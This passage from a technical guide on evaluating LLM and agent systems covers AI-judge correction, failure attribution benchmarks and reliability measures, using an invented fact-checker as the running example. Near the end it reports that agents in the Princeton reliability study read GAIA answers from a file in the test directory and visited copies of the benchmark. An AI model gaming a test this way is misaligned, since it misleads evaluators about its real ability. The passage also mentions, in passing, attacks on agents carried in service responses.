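|---|---|---|
| The 160 human grades alone | 0.75 | ±0.067 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.75 | ±0.101 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.75 | ±0.063 |
| PPI++ | 0.75 | ±0.056 |

The correction does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the human sample only to measure the judge's errors. It leaves out that 75% of the sample was valid, which is good evidence about the other rationales.

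Discarding that fact helps when the sample has a different share of valid outputs from the large set. Suppose the developers had deliberately collected 80 valid and 80 invalid rationales. The judge would pass 76 of the valid ones and 32 of the invalid ones, or 67.5% overall, while people would pass 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 17.5-point difference and wrongly arrive at 64%. The correction would still give 75%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and chose the correction for that reason.

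The choice therefore depends on the sample. PPI++ is better if the sample is a random draw from the outputs being scored. The correction is better if the sample is old or deliberately includes extra failures, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ at least put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval did not include the true value.

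### When people could defend either grade

Both methods treat the human grades as correct, but some rationales, like some claims, could defensibly get either grade. If graders have to choose one, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity depend partly on which they choose.

Choosing a judge by how often it agrees with human graders can lead a team to pick the wrong one. Suppose 20 of 100 rationales are borderline, so that either verdict is reasonable, and the graders happen to fail all of them. Judge A also fails those 20 but makes 10 mistakes on the 80 clear cases. Judge B gets every clear case right and passes the borderline ones. Judge A agrees with the graders on 90 rationales and Judge B on 80, so the team would choose A, although only A made real mistakes.

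*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual validation, in which each rater picks one answer, with methods that account for every answer a rater considers reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges, the usual approach selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse. The 34% figure sometimes cited comes from an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), which tested five models on one dataset of toxic comments.

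The 31% figure is the worst case. The team measured performance on practical uses of a judge, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic. As with claims, the remedy is for graders to mark every grade they could defend and for developers to score the judge by set-valued accuracy.

### Small faults in long runs

A research agent may search for dozens of steps before it writes a long report, and the full record is harder to grade than a rationale of a few sentences. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether judges notice faults in such records. They took runs by capable agents and had a language model insert one fault into one step or one passage of the report, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original.

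The REFLECT benchmark has 140 pairs with faults in reasoning, 132 with faults in tool use and 200 with faults in the final report. In the main test, each of 14 judges scored the two versions in a pair separately (single-answer grading), and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

| Type of fault | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
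| Report quality | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

The chance level for these figures isn't 50%, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gave every run 4 out of 5 would score 0%. Qwen3-32B did score 0% on reasoning faults, far below what random scores would achieve, which suggests that it gave most pairs equal scores. So the results show mainly that one small fault often fails to change the overall score of a long run, not that judges prefer the faulty version half the time.

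The judges did better when they graded smaller pieces. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it graded individual steps instead of whole runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on reports rose from 32.5% to 56.9% when it graded them passage by passage. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the test shows the judge the edited part, whereas an evaluator doesn't know where the fault is and has to grade every step, with a chance of a false alarm at each one. Some faults, such as a report drifting off topic, were easier to detect from the whole text.

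The judges date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. The planted faults are also deliberately subtle, so the success rates don't predict how often a judge would miss a large error. The rates are still a good reason not to ask a judge for one overall score of a long run.

### When a judge saves work

Lee and colleagues asked when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even if it can grade unlimited outputs. At 0.90, the corrected judge is more precise if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark of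 responses to instructions.

That finding applies to the sensitivity and specificity correction. With PPI++, a mediocre judge still helps a little, because the method gives it less weight. In the worked example, 160 human grades plus the judge give an estimate as precise as about 230 human grades alone. At five minutes a grade, the judge saves roughly six hours, and it saves more time whenever the developers need another estimate of the same precision.

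A judge often saves reviewers more work by helping them find faults. No correction can identify which 552 of the 736 rationales are valid, but reviewers can use the judge's individual grades to decide which to read first. The judge fails 138 rationales, of which about 110 are invalid. A reviewer who read only those 138 (19% of the total) would find about 60% of all the invalid rationales, while a random 138 would contain only about 35 invalid ones. The judge passed the other 74 or so invalid rationales, so a newspaper that prints the rationales would still need people to read the 598 that passed.

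## Finding the component that caused a failure

The invented fact-checker fails the joint score on 448 of its 1,000 claims. A reviewer or an AI judge can identify those claims, but the developers still have to work out which part of the system to repair.

### Scoring the components in order

One approach is to score each component only on the cases that earlier components handled correctly. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this method for a system whose router sends each query to one or more specialist agents. The evaluators check the routing, then score retrieval and answers only for correctly routed queries. By studying the routing errors separately, the team raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

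Suppose the fact-checker's retriever finds sufficient evidence for 800 claims. The stage scores are then:

| Component | Cases scored | Passes | Stage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Verdict writer | 800 | 736 | 92% |
| Rationale writer | 736 | 552 | 75% |

Multiplying the three scores gives 0.552, the joint score.

Microsoft recommends the filter because it stops evaluators from blaming a later component for an earlier one's mistake. But it also means that the claims reaching the verdict writer aren't a random sample. The retriever probably does best on easy claims, such as those with one clear source, so the 92% may overstate how well the verdict writer would do on the rest.

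A better retriever can lower the score of an unchanged verdict writer. Suppose a new retriever finds sufficient evidence for 100 more claims, and the verdict writer gets 70 of these harder claims right. The verdict writer's stage score falls from 92% (736 of 800) to 89.6% (806 of 900), even though 70 more claims have both sufficient evidence and a correct verdict. To compare two verdict writers fairly, evaluators should give both the same claims and evidence.

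Stage scores also don't show how a component behaves after an earlier failure. If the retriever finds nothing useful, a good verdict writer should decline to answer, but this method excludes all such cases.

### Replacing one component's output

In a substitution test, evaluators replace one component's output with a correct one, rerun the components after it, and measure the change in the final score. Usmanova and colleagues did this by giving their models the gold evidence instead of the retrieved passages.

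*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a program that captions images. A detector listed words for what the image showed, a language model wrote possible captions from those words alone, and a reranker chose the best one. Online workers corrected the components' outputs for 1,000 images and rated the resulting captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
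|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker. Testing all the corrections together cost $1,850, far less than building three better components would have cost.

Correcting a component's output can also make the final result worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the corrected list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. A developer who saw only that caption might conclude that the correction was wrong.

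The captioning program is a decade old, but the test works for any system whose components exchange output that people can read and correct. It measures how much the system would improve if one component were perfect, so a real repair will usually improve it less.

### Dividing the credit between components

Suppose the fact-checker's developers measure the joint score of four versions of the system:

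| | Current verdict writer | Better verdict writer |
|---|---|---|
| Current retriever | 0.552 | 0.60 |
| Correct evidence | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The two changes together add 0.308, but the share due to each depends on the order. If the developers correct the evidence first, that adds 0.168 and the better writer then adds 0.14. If they improve the writer first, that adds 0.048 and the correct evidence then adds 0.26. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the two orders:

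Credit for retrieval = (0.168 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.214

Credit for the verdict writer = (0.048 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.094

These credits add up to 0.308, the gain from changing both components. Testing one change at a time gives different totals. Changing each component alone in the current system gives gains of 0.168 and 0.048, or 0.216 in total. Undoing each change alone in the improved system gives losses of 0.26 and 0.14, or 0.40 in total. Both totals are off by 0.092, the extra gain from making the changes together. This extra gain arises because some claims need both enough evidence and a writer that reads it correctly. Tests on the current system leave it out, tests on the improved system count it twice, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two components.

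A team with time for only one repair should compare the gains from each repair alone, 0.168 and 0.048, rather than the Shapley values, which include gains that appear only after the other repair has been made.

For n components, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, give the general formula:

Credit for component i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of components other than i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the system's score when the developers have improved only those components. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before component i. The number of versions needed doubles with each added component, so the four modules in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues require 16 versions of the agent, and ten would require 1,024.

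*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotPotQA, the Shapley value in word-overlap F1 was +0.177 for tools and −0.029 for planning. In one set of runs, self-review lowered F1 by 0.072 when the agent had only tools, but raised it by 0.054 when the agent also had step-by-step reasoning. A developer who tested self-review in only one of these two agents could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

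Over ten sets of runs, however, those two effects averaged −0.040 and +0.005, so the evidence that self-review helps in the second case is weak. With the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the other four components to tools changed F1 by only about 0.002. Interference between components may therefore matter less for stronger models.

### The decisive error in one failed run

A developer can't tell from average gains where a particular run went wrong. Researchers usually call this problem failure attribution, and they look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success.

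Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistake at step t, one replaces it with a correct action, keeps the earlier steps, and adjusts the later ones. The mistake is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

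Suppose the fact-checker receives the true claim "Arden's public library is older than Ardenville's" and does the following:

1. It searches only for the history of Ardenville's library.
2. The retriever returns only pages about Ardenville.
3. The verdict writer assumes that Arden's library is newer and answers "false".
4. The rationale repeats this assumption.

The decisive error is in step 1, because a better query would have found both opening dates. A reader would probably notice the unsupported assumption first. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a trace lets evaluators distinguish a fault's origin from the point where it takes effect, the first visible deviation and later symptoms.

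Researchers interpret the definition differently. After correcting a step, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first uncorrected mistake decisive in almost every run, because no later mistakes remain. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) let the run continue from the corrected step, so a later mistake could still make it fail.

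Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also consider which component should have caught a mistake. If the fact-checker had a validator meant to reject unsupported verdicts, they would blame the validator, not the search query. Both answers are useful to a developer, but a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the other wrong.

### How often automatic methods find the error

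Zhang and colleagues introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In each system, agents with different roles, such as searching the web or reading files, worked together to answer questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

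Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method correctly identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it correctly identifies the labelled step. With GPT-4o, the best agent accuracy was 53.5%, when the prompt included the whole log at once. The best step accuracy was 14.2%, when the model received the log one step at a time.

Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted recent models directly. Claude Opus 5 identified the agent responsible for the failure in 82.1% of the longer runs, which came from a hand-built system, and the step that caused it in 35.7%. On the shorter runs, from automatically built systems, it identified the agent in 66.7% and the step in 50.8%. The percentages for the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used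 28 runs, which would give the 35.7% a margin of error of about ±18 points.

Better methods can also help older models. Liao and colleagues' method traces errors backwards from the visible failure and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. With GPT-4o, its step accuracy was 32.8% on the hand-built system and 50.0% on the others, close to that of Claude Opus 5 with a plain prompt.

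*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, on 1,228 failed runs: the 184 in Who&When and 1,044 from a successor, Who&When Pro, whose developers planted an error in each run. The table compares BLADE with a baseline in which the same model receives the whole log at once.

| Runs | Whole log: agent | Whole log: step | BLADE: agent | BLADE: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, hand-built system | 50.0% | 24.1% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
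| Natural errors, automatically built systems | 64.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Planted errors, Magentic-One | 80.4% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Planted errors, DyLAN | 59.9% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Planted errors, MetaGPT | 46.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five groups | 60.3% | 52.0% | 66.8% | 57.6% |

BLADE's step accuracy was 2.2 to 11.1 points higher. The averages look better because three of the five groups have planted errors. The hand-built system in the first row is also Magentic-One, and BLADE found the right step in 31.0% of its natural failures but 80.9% of its planted ones. Run length may explain part of the gap, since accuracy fell to 56.1% on planted Magentic-One runs with more than seven agent steps. The 6.9-point gain on natural failures is also uncertain, because it amounts to just four of 58 runs.

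More complete traces may help locate the cause of a failure as much as better methods do. The TraceElephant benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 220 failed runs and records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. An LLM that could search these traces identified the agent that caused the failure in 65.9% of runs and the step that caused it in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figure for steps fell to 17%.

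### Tracing a handoff and auditing it

Tracing a handoff shows that one step used another's output. Auditing it means checking whether the receiving step used that output correctly.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Tracing connects all three steps but doesn't show where the error began. An audit shows that it began with the misreading and that the final answer faithfully copied it.

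BLADE combines the two:

1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. For each step, the model audits the handoffs from at most two likely sources. It decides whether the step used the source properly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. The model reads the whole log again with these findings and chooses the decisive step. It can choose a step that the audit did not flag.

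Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately on four groups. Tracing alone changed step accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 points compared with the plain log, and adding the audit raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points. Auditing every pair of steps required several times as many checks but was no better on three of the groups.

The audit's findings are much more informative about planted errors than natural ones. When the audit found a new error in a decision, that decision was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in the planted Magentic-One runs and 11.9% of the time in the natural failures. In the natural failures, decisions without such a finding were the decisive step 5.2% of the time. Developers can use the findings to choose which steps to read first, but most flagged steps in natural failures will not be the decisive one.

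### When several steps share the blame

Agent accuracy and step accuracy use one gold label per run, just as ordinary accuracy uses one per claim. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that one label is enough. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Experts can disagree because they have different strategies in mind. One may blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start.

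The benchmark therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and uses NDCG to compare this ranking with a model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a hand-built system and 0.79 on automatically built ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The low scores in earlier research came from the single-label assumption, not from the models' lack of ability, according to In and colleagues.

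This conclusion is too strong. NDCG gives partial credit, so a score of 0.44 can't be compared with a step accuracy of 14%. The experts were also given a different task from the people who labelled Who&When. Two people could agree on the earliest decisive error but disagree about which later steps made things worse. Some marks made by a single expert may also be mistakes.

Chen and colleagues had annotators independently choose one agent and one step per run. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Many runs therefore seem to have one best answer, but others don't, so evaluators should accept any step an expert can defend, as in set-valued accuracy.

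Another option is to label each component separately as at fault (1) or not (0). If the fact-checker's retriever missed a page and its verdict writer misread another, the labels for the retriever, verdict writer and rationale writer would be 1, 1 and 0. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind and has the system's own agents vote on them. Independent votes beat a single LLM evaluator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to settle on the same component, often the wrong one.

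### Testing a suspected cause

Many methods ask a model to predict from the log whether their suggested correction would have worked, instead of testing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened in the same run. They recommend restoring a saved state from partway through the run, changing only the history that the agent sees, such as by correcting an earlier mistake in it, and letting the agent continue. This measures how the history affects the agent. If the mistake also changed something outside the history, such as a file, developers can measure its total effect by restarting from before the mistake.

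Either test needs control runs without the correction. Suppose the developers restart the fact-checker from just before its search. If it fails in 7 of 10 reruns with its original query and in 1 of 10 with a better one, the query probably contributed to the failure. A single successful rerun with the better query would be weak evidence, because the original query also succeeded in 3 of 10.

Restoring the earlier state can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools failed at random 20% of the time. They saved its state at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. At 20 of the points, the restored copies matched each other but not the original run, because the saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Including that position removed every difference. Developers should therefore compare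 a restored copy with the original run, not just with other copies. The final result was the same in every case, so the experiment doesn't show that such differences lead people to blame the wrong step.

When Chen and colleagues let an LLM rerun the system from the steps it suspected, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is modest, but developers can also use the rerun to check whether a proposed repair works.

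### Counting types of failure

A team with hundreds of failed runs can use a taxonomy of failures to look for patterns. MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has 14 types of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that in MAST's data, from more than 1,600 runs, poor coordination and poor system design were as harmful as errors by individual models. It also describes a study of 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

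A common type of failure isn't necessarily an important cause of failed runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's developers often found verification failures in successful runs too. Counts can also reflect a test's design. In a safety benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service. Such responses carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so their high share of successful attacks isn't evidence that they are especially dangerous. Teams should therefore compare how often each problem occurs in failed and successful runs.

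Labels that are unreliable for individual runs can still be useful when counted across many runs. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures, although they often picked the wrong agent in individual runs. The fact-checker's developers could use such counts to choose a component, then run a substitution test on it before repairing it.

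## Testing robustness and repeatability

A substitution test measures how much a repair would help on the test claims, but not whether the system would get those claims right on another run or if users worded them differently. The fact-checker's scores come from a single run of each claim in its original wording. Evaluators can measure how much the scores depend on those conditions by rerunning the claims, first with no changes and then with one change at a time.

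### Repeating each case unchanged

A model can produce different outputs from the same input even when developers turn off random sampling by setting its temperature to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and changes in server load.

Two systems with 92% accuracy can differ in repeatability. System A might get the same 920 of 1,000 claims right on every run, while System B has a 92% chance of getting each claim right on any given run.

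| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Average chance that all five runs are right | 92% | 66% |
| Average chance that at least one of five runs is right | 92% | Almost 100% |

The formula for outcome consistency is

Outcome consistency = average over all cases of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the system gets the case right. A case scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half of them succeed. For System B, (2 × 0.92 − 1)² is 0.71, and the chance of five correct runs in a row is 0.92⁵, or 66%. Researchers often write this last measure as pass^5, and the chance of at least one success in five as pass@5.

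System A's developers can study the 80 claims that it always gets wrong. System B has no consistent set of errors to study, but taking the majority verdict from five runs would raise its accuracy to 99.5% if its errors are independent between runs. The same vote would leave System A at 92% because it makes the same errors in every run.

Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs, because fewer runs are more likely to agree by chance. System B would score 0.76 on average with five runs and 0.80 with three, so evaluators should compare scores only between systems run the same number of times.

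### Changing one thing at a time

After the unchanged runs, evaluators change one feature of the input or the environment and repeat the runs. Before they start, they write down what the correct answer should be after the change. For the claim "Arden has no public library", which is false, the list might look like this:

| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "There's no public library in Arden" | False |
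| Passage order | The town's page moves from first to third | False |
| Irrelevant passage | An article about Arden's school | False |
| Conflicting passage, weaker source | An anonymous post says that Arden never had a library | False |
| Conflicting passage, newer official source | A notice says that the library has closed for good | True |
| Tool failure | The first search times out | False after a retry, or a report that the search failed |
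| Data format | A date changes from 2026-03-05 to 5 March 2026 | False |

The table includes the closure notice because a system that never changed its verdict would pass every other test. Evaluators should test a change of subject area separately, because it replaces the cases themselves.

The unchanged runs provide the baseline for these tests. Two unchanged runs of System B give different verdicts on about 15% of claims (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). If new wording also changes about 15% of the verdicts, the wording probably has no effect. When an AI judge grades the outputs, variation in its grades adds to this baseline.

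Comparing only total accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts. If new wording made 30 correct verdicts wrong and 30 wrong ones correct, accuracy would stay the same although 60 verdicts had changed. Evaluators should therefore compare the verdicts on each claim and count how many changed.

### The Princeton framework

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability. They adapted four recurring concerns to AI agents:

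| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword the task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

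The consistency score is the average of outcome consistency, a score for the similarity of actions and a score for the stability of cost and time. Robustness is the average of three ratios, one for each kind of change:

Robustness ratio = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1

If rewording lowers the fact-checker's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.874, the ratio is 0.95.

After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded. Its predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeded and 0.81 when it failed.

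The other two formulas are

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because good results on other dimensions could hide rare but serious harm. If safety fell from 1.00 to 0.80, an average of all four dimensions would fall by only 0.05. They instead treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard limit. But the safety score is also an average, so an agent that did the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. Teams therefore also need to count severe violations.

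### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The τ-bench results cover only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research found errors in the other 24.

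Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent came third for reliability. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 give separate results for each benchmark:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
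|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their scoring method accounts for part of this gap, because a very weak agent can get a high reliability score. An agent that fails every task, for example, has perfect outcome consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly, but Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists its outcome consistency as 0.84, tied for the highest among the 15 agents.

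Robustness ratios have the same problem, since an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.979, while Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.973. Evaluators should therefore publish the accuracy under each change alongside the ratio.

Claude 3 Haiku's results also support scoring safety separately. Its overall reliability was 0.70, but it broke at least one rule in 64% of the τ-bench tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these rates include its errors. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

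The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. Averaged over both benchmarks, the ratio for reworded tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so some agents lost about a quarter of their successes when only the wording changed. Agents' confidence was often a poor indicator of which tasks they had got right. Given a random pair of one success and one failure, the most accurate agent was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

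Most agents seemed to cope well with tool failures, with 12 of the 15 scoring at least 0.95, but the test exposed them to few failures. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software retried faulty calls up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten would remain after three retries, so the agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of calls.

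The τ-bench results are also less precise than the GAIA results. With 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly ±13 percentage points. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published τ-bench figures are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 matches three runs that disagreed on five of the 26 tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.761 matches disagreement on seven, so the two models differ by only two tasks with inconsistent outcomes.

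Errors in the answer key can also make an agent look unreliable, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. On the original 50 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56. On the 26 checked tasks, these rose to 71.8% and 0.78.

An agent that looks up a benchmark's answers will seem both accurate and consistent. While preparing the final results, the Princeton team found that agents could read GAIA's answers in a file in the test directory and had often visited websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common copies before publishing the scores.

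### Paraphrases that change the task

A robustness ratio for wording is valid only if the rewording leaves the task unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five casual versions of each task, with typos and abbreviations, and instructed it to keep all the information. In one of their examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase replaces that description with "Paris", so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

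In another example, a customer would like to depart after 11 a.m., but one paraphrase turns this preference into a requirement by asking for nothing earlier. If no later flight were available, an agent could be right to book a morning flight under the original wording and to decline to do so under the paraphrase.

These changes can bias the ratio in either direction. A paraphrase can hide an agent's weakness by making the task easier, or make a robust agent look fragile by changing the correct answer. Reviewers should check a sample of paraphrases against the originals, as when relabelling claims, and discard any that change the correct answer.

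### Tests for retrieval systems

For systems that retrieve documents, the correct response to a changed question or document may depend on what the model already knows. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 48,322 questions about some 400 documents on finance, economics and policy. They first ask each question without documents to see whether the model can answer from memory, then change the question, the document or both.

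The question changes include typos, synonyms, different grammar and added irrelevant information. For the documents, the researchers define these correct responses:

| Document | Model knew the answer | Model did not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Reworded by translating it into another language and back | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Original without the words that contain the answer | Correct answer | "No such information" |
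| Results from a real retriever | Correct answer | Correct answer if the results contain it, otherwise "no such information" |

Overall robustness is the share of question and document combinations that get the correct response. Five wordings of a question and four documents make 20 combinations, so 16 correct responses would give a score of 0.80. Query robustness keeps the original document and varies only the question's wording, and document robustness does the reverse.

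Document robustness was the lowest score, whatever the size or design of the model that wrote the answers. Systems were also less robust on questions that required facts from several passages. Some mid-sized models were more robust than several larger ones.

RARE rewards a model for answering from memory after the researchers remove the evidence, but this rule doesn't suit every product. A fact-checker that promises readers a source should instead report that it found no evidence, even if the model can answer correctly from memory. Answering from memory is also risky in RARE's own subject areas, where facts such as interest rates change. Developers who use the benchmark should first replace this rule with one that fits their product.

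### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Retrievers often return passages that look relevant but don't help. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) measured how much such text can harm a model's reasoning on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had one verified answer and two versions, one with an irrelevant passage added. The passage typically added 37 words to a problem of about 226 words and left the correct answer unchanged.

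Akimitsu presented each version with and without a request for an explanation. Thirty-eight models answered everything five times at temperature zero, which produced 45,402 scored responses. When the prompt requested an explanation, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.579 | 0.459 |
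| Final answer follows from the stated reasoning | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Consistency of the answer over five runs | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The passage cut the rate of correct answers by 13 percentage points, giving a robustness ratio of 0.79. When models were not asked for an explanation, the rate fell from 0.552 to 0.436, which gives the same ratio. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and the most affected model lost 27.3 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as those with no reasoning mode.

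Repeating the runs or checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning would not have revealed the issue, because both measures hardly changed. Asking the models about difficulty would not have helped either, because they tended to rate the problems as easier when the passage was present.

Akimitsu's consistency measure depends on how often the answer changes from one run to the next, whereas Princeton's outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeds. A model that gave five different wrong answers would score 0.2 on Akimitsu's measure and 1.00 on Princeton's. To find out whether a "consistently wrong" system repeats one mistake, evaluators need to compare the answers themselves.

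This is strong evidence that irrelevant text can mislead many models, since each problem serves as its own control and nearly every model did worse. An AI judge, Grok 4.3, graded the answers, but a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of 2,750 responses. The size of the effect may not carry over to fact-checking, because exam questions usually contain only what a student needs, and a model may therefore have good reason to try to use everything in them. A fact-checker's developers can run the same test by adding one irrelevant passage to the stored evidence for each claim.

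### Generating tests from required behaviour

The changes tested so far are general ones that evaluators can apply to any case. Behaviour-driven testing, a method from software engineering, starts from what a particular product must do. Testers write each requirement as a situation, an event and an expected result, usually in the form "given, when, then". For a version of the fact-checker that can answer "cannot decide", they might write:

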